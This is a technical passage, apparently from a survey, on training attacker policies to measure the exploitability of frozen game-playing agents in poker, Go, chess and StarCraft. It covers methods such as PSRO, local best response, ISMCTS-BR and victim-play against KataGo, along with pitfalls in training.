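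Memory that lasts from one game to the next causes a similar problem. If each game has only one round and the same victim remembers the attacker's choice from the previous game, it chooses heads with probability $1-p$. The policy-gradient update above then moves $p$ to 0.5, where the score is zero, although an attacker that also remembered the previous game could win every time. Resetting the victim's memory before each game can fix this. If the victim will keep its memory in real use, the attacker should instead train on each match as one long game, with a memory that lasts as long as the victim's.

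### A different victim each game

Sometimes the attacker faces a victim chosen at random from several frozen policies at the start of each game. The problem is stationary if the selection probabilities stay fixed, but the attacker has to infer which victim it is facing from the victim's play. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, point out that the victim's identity is a hidden variable, which the attacker can handle by using the full history of the game as its state.

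Suppose one victim chooses heads 90% of the time, another chooses heads 10% of the time, and the attacker is equally likely to face either. In the first round, heads and tails are equally likely, so the attacker can't expect to win anything. If the victim chooses heads, the probability that it is the one that favors heads rises to 0.9, and the chance of heads in the next round is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An attacker that remembers the first round can now expect to score 0.64, while one without memory can expect zero in every round.

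Bighashdel and colleagues use Kuhn's theorem to treat the mixture as a single victim. Under the theorem, if a player has perfect recall, choosing at random between whole policies is equivalent to following one policy that randomises at each information state. In this example, that policy plays heads half the time in the first round and 82% of the time after playing heads in the first round.

The attacker's score is a lower bound on the exploitability of the mixture, not of each policy in it. An attacker that knows which victim it faces can score 0.8 in every round, including the first, so its score would overstate the mixture's exploitability. Training curves against a mixture are noisy because the score depends on which victims are drawn. Plotting a separate curve for each victim shows whether the attacker beats all of them or only the weakest.

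### Search limited by the clock

Chess and Go programs usually search a tree of possible moves, and how well they play depends partly on how many positions they examine before each move, called the number of visits. If a time limit stops the search, the number of visits depends on how busy the computer is. A program that examines 800 positions a second makes 800 visits in a one-second search when it runs alone, but only about 100 if eight games share the machine equally.

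If the load on the machine varies at random but its probabilities stay the same, it acts as another chance event, and a best response exists. If the load changes during training, perhaps because the attacker's own learning competes for the same processor, the victim gets weaker or stronger. The attacker's score may then jump when a job starts or stops, and a high score may disappear when someone tests the attacker on an idle computer. Fixing the victim's number of visits removes the problem.

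A program that keeps its search tree between moves also has memory, so the state should include the tree. The experimenter should clear the tree between games.

### Old data in the replay buffer

Many Q-learning programs store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Against a frozen victim, old data remain valid because Q-learning can learn from moves that an earlier version of the attacker made. But each stored reward and next state depends on the victim's behaviour, so if the experimenter swaps the victim, the old data no longer match the problem the attacker faces.

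Suppose the old victim in matching pennies chose heads 80% of the time and the new one does so 30% of the time. Choosing heads scored 0.6 against the old victim but scores −0.4 against the new one. If a fraction $f$ of the buffer comes from the old victim, the attacker's estimate for heads settles near

$$0.6f-0.4(1-f)=f-0.4$$

The attacker therefore prefers heads until the old data make up less than 40% of the buffer. If the buffer holds the latest 200,000 games, this takes 120,000 new games. The training curve drops at the swap, stays low and then recovers, even though the best response to the new victim scores 0.4 from the start.

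In games with hidden cards, stale data also distort the attacker's beliefs. A bet from a victim that often bluffs suggests a different hand than a bet from one that never bluffs. The attacker can correct for this by weighting each stored game by how likely it would be under the current policies, but these weights multiply from move to move and become very noisy in long games. Holeček and Lisý had to cap them in a small version of Battleship to stop training from diverging. The simplest remedy is to empty the buffer whenever the victim changes, including when a curriculum moves from weak victims to strong ones.

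### Fictitious self-play

Some methods deliberately train against a changing opponent because they aim to find an equilibrium. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of its opponent's past policies. Rudolph and colleagues explain that playing this average is equivalent to picking one of the past policies at random before each game. After 100 rounds, a new response changes the average by about 1%, so the opponent changes more and more slowly. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies converge to an equilibrium, though the individual responses may keep switching.

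Heinrich and Silver introduced neural fictitious self-play, which replaces the exact calculations with two networks for each player. One uses Q-learning on recent games to approximate a best response. The other approximates the player's average policy by learning to imitate its past best responses. The imitation network learns from a memory in which every past example is equally likely to be kept, so early behaviour counts as much as recent behaviour.

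Before each game, the player chooses the best-response network with probability 0.1 and the average network otherwise. If it always chose the average network, it would generate no examples of best-response play for that network to imitate. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent examples for imitation, training in Leduc poker diverged. Progress stalled when they raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.5. At a probability of 1, the method becomes ordinary deep Q-learning in self-play, and neither the current policy nor the average policy approached an equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver attribute this failure to data that covered a narrow range of situations and changed too abruptly.

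The approximation can slow convergence even in tiny games. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that in matching pennies, exact fictitious play converged in 200 iterations, while the neural version took more than 3,000.

### PSRO and Anytime PSRO

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the opponent fixed for longer. Each player starts with a small population of policies, and the method repeats four steps:

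1. Play every policy in one population against every policy in the other, and record the average scores in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and solve it, usually for a Nash equilibrium. The solution gives the probability of using each policy.
3. Freeze these mixtures and use reinforcement learning to train a response to each one.
4. Add the new responses to the populations.

The third step is the same problem as attacking a victim drawn from a fixed mixture. The mixture changes only between rounds, so each round can start with an empty replay buffer.

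Training a response to a fixed opponent is also the step that takes the most computation. In poker experiments, Bighashdel and colleagues ran 100 rounds with 10,000 games per response. They halved the number of games by training both players' responses on the same games, in which each player followed its current mixture of strategies. This worked in Kuhn poker, which is tiny, but stopped improving in Leduc poker because the shared games missed many of the positions that a better response would reach. Mixing in moves from the responses being trained restored most of the accuracy, but each response then learned against an opponent slightly different from the intended one.

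PSRO can get worse before it gets better. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, illustrate this with a game in which the second strategy beats the first by 1 point, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third draw. A population that contains only the first strategy has an exploitability of 1. PSRO adds the second strategy, which wins the two-strategy game, and so plays it all the time. The third strategy then beats it by 2, so the exploitability has doubled. (McAleer and colleagues add the two seats together and give these figures as 2 and 4.)

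Playing the first strategy with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 would be safer. The second strategy gains 2/3 × 1 against this mixture and the third gains 1/3 × 2, so the exploitability is only 2/3. Anytime PSRO looks for mixtures like this by considering opponents outside the population. It starts with equal probabilities, trains a response for a few steps, shifts the mixture towards policies that do better against that response, and repeats. With exact calculations, exploitability never rises from one round to the next. The reinforcement-learning version has no such guarantee, because its response is only approximate and the mixture it trains against changes during training.

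In Leduc, McAleer and colleagues updated the mixture about once every 10,000 steps and kept the latest 200,000 steps in the replay buffer, so the response learned from games against roughly the last 20 versions of the mixture. Anytime PSRO still did about as well as PSRO, and its progress was much smoother. It did better than PSRO in a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a game of simultaneous bids. In a game with continuous actions, PSRO took about 5 million training games to become less exploitable than its random starting policy, while Anytime PSRO stayed less exploitable than PSRO throughout.

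For the last two games, McAleer and colleagues estimated exploitability by training attackers from scratch against frozen copies of each method's policies. These estimates are lower bounds, so part of the difference between methods could come from how hard it was to train attackers against their policies.

Solving the third step perfectly doesn't ensure fast progress overall. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that for any rule that chooses the mixture from the table of scores alone, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first, even with exact best responses. Anytime PSRO uses more information, but it doesn't check whether a new response improves the population as a whole. The method Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose trains several candidate responses and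 keeps the one that leaves the population least exploitable.

These methods may not be worth the trouble even for finding equilibria. In 7,000 training runs, Rudolph and colleagues found that neural fictitious self-play and PSRO did no better than well-tuned policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Someone who only wants to test one frozen victim needs to run only the third step, once.

### Learning the rules or learning the opponent

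Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next observation and reward, and then practise in games simulated by that model. This reduces the number of real games they need, but Holeček and Lisý argue that a model that isn't given the opponent's actions can't distinguish the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. If heads wins 60% of the time, the reason may be that the opponent chooses heads 60% of the time, or that the rules make heads more likely to win. In Battleship, a player's model might learn where past opponents tended to place their ships as if those positions were part of the game. It would then make bad predictions against an opponent that places them elsewhere.

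A test of the argument used a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the reward whenever either player chooses paper. One model was given both players' actions during training, and the other was given only one player's. Both learned to predict perfectly which moves were legal and when the game would end. The reward error fell to zero for the model given both players' actions, but rose during training to about 1.0 for the other.

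The second model could still be useful to an attacker, despite the test's result. If an opponent randomizes its moves, no model can predict each reward exactly without seeing them, even when the opponent is frozen. But the attacker needs only the averages $T_v$ and $r_v$ to find a best response, and these combine the rules with the victim's policy just as the second model does.

The confusion matters when the victim changes, because the attacker then has to relearn the whole model. A model that is given both players' actions can keep what it has learned about the rules. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, nine examples are enough to learn the rules, one for each pair of moves. Using the victim's actions to train the model doesn't invalidate the lower bound, as long as the finished attacker chooses its moves using only the information available to it under the rules.

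## Choosing the learning method and the access to the opponent

### Calculating instead of training

If the game is small enough, a program can compute an exact best response, so there is no need to train an attacker. Rudolph and colleagues released exp-a-spiel, which does this in 27 seconds for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 47 seconds for 3-by-3 hidden Hex. The times are the same for the "abrupt" versions of these games, in which a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. OpenSpiel's general-purpose code ran out of memory on all four games, even on a machine with 256 gigabytes.

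The program is fast because it works with information states rather than full states. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe has 20 billion states but only 6 million information states. exp-a-spiel writes the victim's policy as a list $y$ with one entry for each sequence of moves the victim can make, equal to the product of the victim's probabilities along that sequence. It then multiplies this list by a payoff table $A$:

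$$g=A\,y$$

Each entry of $g$ is the sum of the attacker's payoffs over all games that end after one particular sequence of the attacker's moves, with each payoff weighted by the probability that the victim makes its moves in that game. Backward induction over the attacker's information states takes time proportional to the number of those states. The table $A$ is too big to store, so the program generates entries as it needs them and splits the work by the first two moves of the game.

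In a 2020 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues compared calculating an exact best response with learning an approximate one. In Leduc poker, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds against a victim stored as a table, while their learning method took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. They saw no strong argument for training an attacker where the exact calculation is feasible.

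*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes exact exploitability in games that are more than 10,000 times larger than Leduc but whose information states still fit in memory. A slow victim can make this calculation impractical even in a game of manageable size. If a victim searches for one second before each move, collecting its action probabilities for six million information states takes about 70 days on one machine.

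Holeček and Lisý calculated NashConv exactly in Leduc, Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a five-card version of Goofspiel, and trained attackers only for 13-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a 5-by-5 board.

### Attackers that need only the victim's moves

The easiest attackers to set up treat the victim as a black box that receives a position and returns a move. They work even if the victim runs on someone else's server, as long as it stays fixed. These attackers usually learn with deep Q-networks (DQN) or PPO.

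DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Each update uses a random batch of past steps from a replay buffer.

Dewey and colleagues trained a separate attacker against Solly for each seat. Each attacker was a small DQN network with three hidden layers of 64 units. It trained for a million steps, with a replay buffer of the latest 100,000 steps and batches of 32, and its rate of random exploration fell to 10% during training. They tested each attacker every 5,000 steps. They also tried a network with hidden layers four times as large and batches of 128, which scored no higher. The original network was therefore probably not too small, but a larger one with the same exploration schedule could miss the same weaknesses.

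PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy moves after each batch of games. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let $A$ now stand for the advantage, as in the earlier formula for policy gradients. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the stated limits. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good action gets no further credit once its probability has risen by a fifth. If each batch raises the probability by exactly this much, an action that starts at 1% needs about 22 batches to reach 50%. This prevents one lucky batch from wrecking the policy, but slows down an attacker that has just found a rare winning move.

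DQN can reuse data from old games, which helps when games against the opponent are slow to run. PPO normally discards its data after a few updates, but it can handle continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, which basic DQN cannot.

Holeček and Lisý trained ten PPO attackers for each seat, which differed only in their random seeds. Each attacker trained for 3,000 gradient updates and then played 100,000 test games. Holeček and Lisý then added the highest scores from the two seats. They warn that this sum is comparable only with results from the same training budget, not with exact NashConv.

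The highest of several measured scores tends to be slightly too high, because it partly reflects luck. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and ten equally good attackers each win about half their games. With 100,000 test games each, the highest of the ten scores is too high by about 0.005 on average, which hardly matters. With 140 games each, it is too high by about 0.13. You can remove this bias by testing the chosen attacker again on new games.

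*FootsiesGym* (2026) trained PPO attackers against frozen agents in a fighting game and tested each attacker in about 140 games. Agents trained with one of its methods, EMAgnet, beat those trained with PPO. But the attackers trained against the EMAgnet agents consistently scored highest, so ordinary matches would have been a misleading guide to which agents were hardest to exploit.

Authors also report these attackers' results in different units. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a PPO attacker until it stops improving and calls the attacker's success rate the victim's exploitability. One victim's exploitability is 0.99 by this measure. In a symmetric game without draws, even an unexploitable victim would score 0.5, so the figure can't be compared with exploitability as defined earlier.

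### Local best response

Local best response uses more information about the victim and needs no training. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, designed it for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where each player has two private cards and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. The attacker must be able to ask for the victim's action probabilities with any hand the victim might hold. It plays as follows:

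1. At the start, treat every two-card hand the victim could have as equally likely.
2. After each action by the victim, multiply the probability of each hand by the victim's probability of taking that action with it. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Estimate the value of calling and of each bet size under consideration. Assume that the victim may fold immediately after a bet, but that otherwise nobody bets again.
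4. Take the action with the highest estimate, or fold if none is above zero.

The second step is Bayes' rule, and it involves no approximation. The third is where the method cuts corners. Let $P$ be the size of the pot, $f$ the probability that the victim folds to a bet of size $b$, and $w$ the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. If the attacker has nothing to call, the estimated value of the bet is

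$$U(b)=fP+(1-f)\big[w(P+b)-(1-w)b\big]$$

Suppose the pot is 100 and the attacker would win 40% of the time if nobody bet again, so checking is worth 40. If the attacker bets 100, the victim folds half the time, and the attacker beats the remaining hands 25% of the time. The bet is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100) = 37.5, so the attacker checks. If the victim instead folded 60% of the time, the bet would be worth 50, so the attacker would bet. A black-box attacker would have to play many similar hands to tell these two folding rates apart, whereas local best response can calculate the rate directly from the victim's policy.

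The attacker can ask what the victim would do with other hands without breaking the rules of the game. It learns nothing from the answers about the victim's actual hand beyond what the victim's actions have already shown, so the attacker's average winnings are still a valid lower bound. When a victim can only provide random samples of its behaviour, Lisý and Bowling average several samples to estimate the probabilities and draw a separate one for the victim's actual move. If they used the same sample for both, the attacker could learn something about the move in advance.

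According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the chance of winning when both players call to the end is quick to compute exactly in hold'em. But it can be a poor guide to the value of a hand, because it ignores later decisions. Against a victim that always calls, with 200 big blinds per player, the best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above a half. This earns about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes a half, even if there are more cards to come, and it earned only 34. When Lisý and Bowling forced it to check or call in the first two rounds, it earned 49.

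Waiting to bet also helped against strong programs. With 56 bet sizes available from the first round, local best response won 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Slumbot, a leading program in 2016. With those sizes available only in the last two rounds, it won the 3,763 mentioned earlier. One reason, according to *DeepStack* (2017), is that without early bets, more hands continue until the pot is larger, when the victim's mistakes cost more.

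A true best response can never do worse when it has more options, but local best response can. Against an older program called Hyperborean, it won 1,048 when it could only fold or call, and 619 when it could also use the 56 bet sizes. It can even lose to a victim known to be exploitable. In a version of the game with only four types of action, one victim was exactly exploitable for 90, but local best response with the same options lost 536 to it. That result alone would have given Lisý and Bowling no evidence of a weakness. When local best response could use the 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 from the same victim, which had prepared for only a few bet sizes.

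With 1,326 possible two-card hands and 56 bet sizes, the attacker may need more than 74,000 times the computation of an ordinary game. Many poker programs calculate their policy for all hands at once, which can reduce the factor to about 57. A batch of 1,000 hands took up to eight hours with 56 bet sizes and under half an hour with only folding and calling.

### ISMCTS-BR

The main weakness of local best response is its hand-written estimate of what happens after the next action. Timbers and colleagues replaced this estimate with a neural network's and searched more than one step ahead. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, is based on Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly simulates the rest of the game and spends more simulations on moves that have done well. "IS" stands for "information set", another name for an information state.

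To choose a move in information state $s$, the attacker repeats the following steps, typically hundreds of times:

1. **Sample the hidden state.** Draw a history $h$, including the victim's cards, from the exact probabilities $P(h\mid s)$ given by the earlier formula.
2. **Simulate play from that history.** When it is the victim's turn, draw a move from the victim's real policy. When it is the attacker's turn, choose the action with the largest value of

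$$Q(s',a)+k\,p(a\mid s')\frac{\sqrt{N(s')}}{1+n(s',a)}$$

3. **Estimate the result.** If the game ends, use the final score. If the simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, add it and use the network's estimate of its value.
4. **Back up the result.** Update the average score and the visit count of each action the attacker took along the way.

In the formula, $s'$ is the attacker's information state at that point in the simulation. $Q$ is the average result of action $a$ so far, $n$ is the number of times the search has selected it, and $N$ is the total number of visits to $s'$. The term $p$ is the network's initial estimate of how promising each action is, and $k$ controls the amount of exploration. An action with a good average or few visits gets a higher total.

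Each simulation has a definite hidden state, but the attacker stores its statistics by information state, so it has to choose the same way whatever cards the victim holds. If it kept separate statistics for each true state, it would choose as though it could see the victim's cards, like the illegal attacker in the bluffing game.

When the simulations are finished, the attacker chooses its real move according to how often the search visited each action. The network then learns from the completed game by reducing the loss

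$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\hat\pi(a)\log p(a\mid s)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the network's predicted value $v$ with the game's result $z$. The second pulls the network's move probabilities $p$ towards the search's visit frequencies $\hat\pi$, and the third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. A better network makes the next search more accurate, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

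#### Why the belief has to be right

Earlier versions of this search did not draw hidden states from the correct probabilities. Timbers and colleagues note that such a search can beat simple opponents but does not converge to a best response however long it runs.

In the bluffing game, for example, suppose the victim always bets with a high card but bets with only a fifth of its low cards. When it bets, it has a high card with probability 0.5/0.6 = 5/6. Calling then earns −1.33 on average and folding earns −1, so the attacker should fold. A search that deals the victim high and low cards equally often would estimate the value of calling as 0, and more simulations would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

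An attacker that always folds earns −0.2 per hand, which is 0.13 above the game value of −0.33. An attacker that follows the faulty search always calls and earns −0.4, which is below the game value, so the victim would appear to have no weakness.

The search needs to weight the hidden states by their probability only at its starting position. After that, it simulates the opponent's moves using the opponent's real policy, so hidden states occur with the correct probabilities at later information states.

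To calculate the weights, the attacker has to list every hidden state the victim might be in. In hold'em this is easy, because the victim can hold at most 1,225 hands once the attacker has seen its own two cards. If two players each held 13 cards from an ordinary deck, there would be 8.1 billion possibilities, and the attacker would need the victim's action probabilities for each one. Timbers and colleagues therefore restrict the method to games with small belief spaces, where a computer can store the whole list. In chess and Go nothing is hidden, so there is only one possible state and the attacker can skip the first step.

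#### When the victim is slow or returns only moves

ISMCTS-BR queries the victim's policy many times during each search. If the victim returns moves but not probabilities, the attacker can sample many moves in the same position to estimate the probabilities, or train another network to imitate the victim. Imitation also helps when the victim is slow. An inaccurate imitation makes the attacker weaker, but its score against the real victim is still a lower bound on the best response's score.

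The Go experiments used a shortcut of this kind. The victim was AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with tree search and ran 800 simulations before each real move. Inside the attacker's search, Timbers and colleagues replaced the full program with its network alone.

Even with this shortcut, the method needs a lot of computing power. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU v4 chips to play games and four TPU v2 chips to train the network. When the 2020 version was tuned for games with hidden information, the number of simulations per move had a very large effect on the results, while the network's architecture made little difference.

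### Victim-play and adversarial tree search

Wang and colleagues used a similar approach to attack KataGo, which, like AlphaZero, normally learns from games against itself. They replaced this self-play with victim-play, in which the attacker plays a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from positions where it is the attacker's turn. Learning from the victim's turns would teach the attacker to imitate KataGo rather than beat it.

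Wang and colleagues also had to change the search so that it used the victim's network to predict the victim's moves, a method they call adversarial Monte Carlo tree search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's moves with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. An attacker that did this would prepare for an opponent that plays like the attacker. The new search needs what they call grey-box access, meaning that the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but can't see its weights.

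They tested three versions, which differ only in how they predict the victim's moves:

- **S (sample)** draws each move from the victim's network, without any search. This is an accurate model of a victim that doesn't search, but it underestimates one that does.
- **S++** averages the network's output over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does by default. This can take up to eight times as many network evaluations.
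- **R (recursive)** runs a new search for the victim each time it has to predict a move. With the same settings as the real victim, it gives the right probabilities, though the victim's actual move may still differ because its search is partly random.

R multiplies the compute needed for the attacker's search by the victim's number of visits. It needs about eight times as much compute as S against a victim that makes 8 visits, and about 4,000 times as much against one that makes 4,096.

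Wang and colleagues trained an attacker with S against versions of KataGo that didn't search, and it won all 160 test games against such a victim. When the victim was allowed 8 visits per move, the attacker won only 15% of games with S, but 88% with R. It used the same network, trained with S, in both cases, so the difference came entirely from predicting the victim's moves more accurately.

Giving the attacker a larger search with S didn't help, because the attacker looked further ahead but still assumed that the victim didn't search. With R, the attacker's win rate fell to 8% when the victim used 16 visits, even though R still modelled the victim correctly. The attacker relied on a mistake that KataGo apparently makes much less often with a little more search.

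Training against a victim that searches can make R unnecessary. Wang and colleagues later trained an attacker this way, and it did so well with S that R brought no improvement against victims with up to 128 visits. S++ did no better than S either. This is probably because the attacker's network learns from the results of real games, so it can learn which positions lead to wins even if S predicts the victim's next move badly.

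Such training still takes a lot of computation because the victim runs its own search. The later attacker used 14% as much computation as KataGo's training but played less than 2% as many games, since the victim searched heavily towards the end of the attacker's training.

Wang and colleagues also proposed an alternative to R that uses less compute, which is to train a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves the victim makes after searching. This would be about as fast as S during play, but starting from a copy requires access to the victim's weights. Starting from a random network would not require the weights, but they expect it to need a very large number of games. An earlier attack on robot-control policies needed tens of millions of steps to learn to imitate the victim.

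### Comparing the methods

More access gives the attacker more ways to find a weakness, but doesn't ensure a higher score. Local best response uses the victim's exact action probabilities and can still lose to a victim that a black-box attacker might beat. So it makes sense to start with a method that takes little compute, even when more access is available.

| Method | Access to the victim | Cost | Guarantee | Typical fault |
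|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | Action probabilities in every information state | 27 to 47 seconds for the 3-by-3 board games | A true best response | Runs out of time or memory in large games |
| DQN or PPO | Moves only | Often a million or more steps per attacker | A lower bound | Settles on a weak response |
| Local best response | Action probabilities for every possible hand | No training, but many queries per move | A lower bound | Bets too early, and depends heavily on the bet sizes allowed |
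| ISMCTS-BR | Action probabilities for every possible hidden state | More than 100 specialised chips in the published experiments | A lower bound; the search itself can converge if its beliefs are correct | Can't handle too many hidden states |
| Victim-play with S or S++ | The network's output in any position | One network evaluation per predicted move for S, up to eight for S++ | A lower bound | Underestimates a victim that searches |
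| Victim-play with R | The victim's full search in any position | The cost of S times the victim's visits | A lower bound | Too slow against a victim with many visits |

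## Getting the attacker to its first wins

A new attacker plays more or less at random, and random play almost never beats a strong victim. If the only reward is the final result, an attacker that loses every game gets the same reward whatever it plays, so training can't favor its better moves until it wins, or at least draws, by accident.

### A lock with one combination

Suppose the attacker makes ten moves per game, with four options each time, and the victim loses to exactly one sequence of moves and beats all the others. There are $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ sequences, so random play needs about a million games on average to win once. Rudolph and colleagues used a budget of 10 million steps for each run. That would allow a million games here, and with random play 39% of runs would finish without a win. The victim would look unbeatable in those runs, even though a best response wins every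 game.

If the attacker instead found out after each move whether the move was right, it would need four tries per move on average, or 40 for all ten moves. An eleventh move would add an average of four tries with this feedback, but would quadruple the expected number of games without it.

Wins also remain rare after the first one. With the PPO limit described earlier, a batch containing a win raises the probability of each winning move by about a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.30. This multiplies the chance of winning by $1.2^{10}$, or about six, so the second win still takes about 170,000 more games on average. Exploring around a favourite move can take far longer. If the attacker plays its favourite 90% of the time and a random move otherwise, and all ten favourites are wrong, it finds the winning combination about once in $10^{16}$ games.

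### Settling for a draw

Now suppose the attacker can claim a draw before its first move. A loss is worth 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. If the attacker gets each move of the lock right with probability $p$, it wins with probability $p^{10}$. Playing is better than claiming the draw only if $p^{10}>0.5$, or $p>0.933$.

| Chance of getting each move right | Expected score from playing on | Score from the draw |
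|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

An attacker that improves its policy in small steps starts at the top of this table and learns to take the draw. It then plays the lock less and less often, so $p$ hardly improves. If it plays the lock with probability $q$, its score is $qp^{10}+0.5(1-q)$. The derivative of the score with respect to $p$ is $10qp^9$, which approaches zero as $q$ does. The score settles at 0.5, half of what a best response would get, and the training curve looks as though the attacker has finished learning.

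One remedy is to count draws as losses during training. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) did this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, where simulated robots trained against each other at sumo and each lost 1,000 points for a draw, the same as for a defeat. The attacker then has no reason to prefer a draw to a loss, but it still has to find its first win. The change also alters the goal. The attacker now prefers winning 40% of games and losing the rest to drawing every game, even though drawing every game is worth more under the real rules. The experimenter should therefore score the finished attacker under the real rules.

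### AlphaZero in chess and Go

In the 2020 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaZero to play chess, saved it at several points, and trained attackers against the saved versions. The attackers beat the version saved after 50,000 batches of training data, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. Repeat runs gave similar results. Timbers and colleagues explained the failures by saying that the attacker could not find an initial weakness, so it never won and had nothing to learn from.

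With search, the victim could beat level 5 of Stockfish, a standard chess program, but no higher level, and without search it couldn't beat level 0. It probably had plenty of weaknesses, and a high level of Stockfish might have given a better lower bound than the trained attacker did. Timbers and colleagues suggested first training the attacker's network to predict the results of AlphaZero's games against itself, but they did not report trying it. The final version of the paper, from 2022, leaves out the chess experiment, so their explanation is still a guess.

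The final version includes a Go experiment in which the attacker got past this stage. The attacker played against two AlphaZero agents, each running 800 simulations per move. One had learned to predict each game's final result, and the other had learned from its own estimates 25 steps later. By the end of training, the attacker won about 20% of games against the first and 40% against the second. With the colours split evenly, the break-even rate is 50%, so neither result was evidence that the agents were exploitable.

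Timbers and colleagues then trained an attacker in stages. It started against AlphaZero with 1 simulation per move and continued, with the same network, against 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. They report a win rate of around 90% but don't say in the text how many simulations AlphaZero used. Wang and colleagues read the paper's graph as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against it with 800 simulations.

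If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, a 65% win rate gives a score of 0.3 and a 90% win rate gives 0.8. The attackers trained without stages scored −0.6 and −0.2, well below both figures, so they were far from best responses.

The first agent won only 23% of its games against the second, but Timbers and colleagues judged it less exploitable because the attacker won 20% of games against it and 40% against the second. The first agent may have had fewer weaknesses, or it may just have been harder to learn against.

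In the 2020 experiments, a Go attacker beat a different AlphaZero agent at every search setting, though it took longer when AlphaZero searched more. It won by exploiting the scoring rules. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and given AlphaZero the win, but most Go software leaves them on the board. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed, and AlphaZero lost a game that its network had rated a certain win. An attacker can discover this strategy by chance without playing Go well, which may be why it found a first win in Go and not in chess.

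### Starting with a weaker victim

Training in stages uses a curriculum, a sequence of opponents ordered from easy to hard. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, points out that self-play creates a curriculum by itself, since the opponent improves along with the learner. Freezing the victim makes the problem stationary but removes this automatic curriculum, so the experimenter has to supply the easier opponents.

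In the lock game, the weakest victim might check only the first move, the next the first two, and so on. At each stage the attacker knows all the moves but one, and needs four games on average to find it. Ten stages take about 40 games instead of a million. This works only because the moves that beat each weak victim are also the first moves needed to beat the next one. If the weak victims had a second, easier weakness, the attacker might learn to exploit that instead and have to start again when a later victim no longer had it.

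A result by Zhang and colleagues helps explain why small steps are safer. If a mixture of opponents has only one best response, that policy is still the best response after a small enough change in the mixture. For example, paper is the best response to the earlier rock-paper-scissors victim, which plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Paper remains the best response until more than a sixth of the victim's total probability moves from rock to paper, at which point scissors becomes the best response. The result doesn't establish whether going from 1 simulation to 10 is a small enough change for a Go program.

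An attacker can also start with easier positions instead of easier opponents. In the lock, it could begin with nine correct moves already made, then eight, and so on. This also takes about 40 games, but someone has to know the nine moves. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) tested a curriculum that starts with endgames in Reversi and Racing Kings, a chess variant. In Racing Kings, the program with the curriculum won more games early in training than the one without it, but at one point it lost some of what it had learned. In Reversi, the two programs did about equally well after the same number of training rounds, although the one with the curriculum used fewer examples per round.

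A victim that searches is easy to weaken because the experimenter can reduce its search. Wang and colleagues did this with KataGo and also used older saved versions of it. An experimenter who can access only the finished victim on someone else's server may be unable to do either.

### AlphaStar's exploiters

DeepMind used a curriculum that adjusts itself for AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a league of "main agents", which learn to play well in general, and "main exploiters", which look for weaknesses in the main agents. When an exploiter's chance of beating a current main agent is below 20%, it spends half its games on earlier versions. If it beats an earlier version with probability $x$, it meets that version with a frequency proportional to

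$$x(1-x)$$

An opponent that the attacker beats half the time comes up about 25 times as often as one it beats 1% of the time. The attacker never plays opponents it always beats, because it would learn little from those games.

An exploiter finishes when it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when it reaches a time limit. A frozen copy then joins the league as an opponent, and the exploiter resets to its starting network, which imitates human players. An exploiter that stops at 70% may not have found a best response, and the main agents keep learning while it trains. The exploiters are meant to improve the main agents, not to measure how exploitable those agents are.

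Restarting from scratch also discards skills that the next exploiter has to relearn. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of league training in StarCraft II, describes exploiters that can instead continue training or inherit an earlier network. Each trains for at least 76 million steps, or about 12 hours, before checking whether to do either.

### Learning from lost games and from other players

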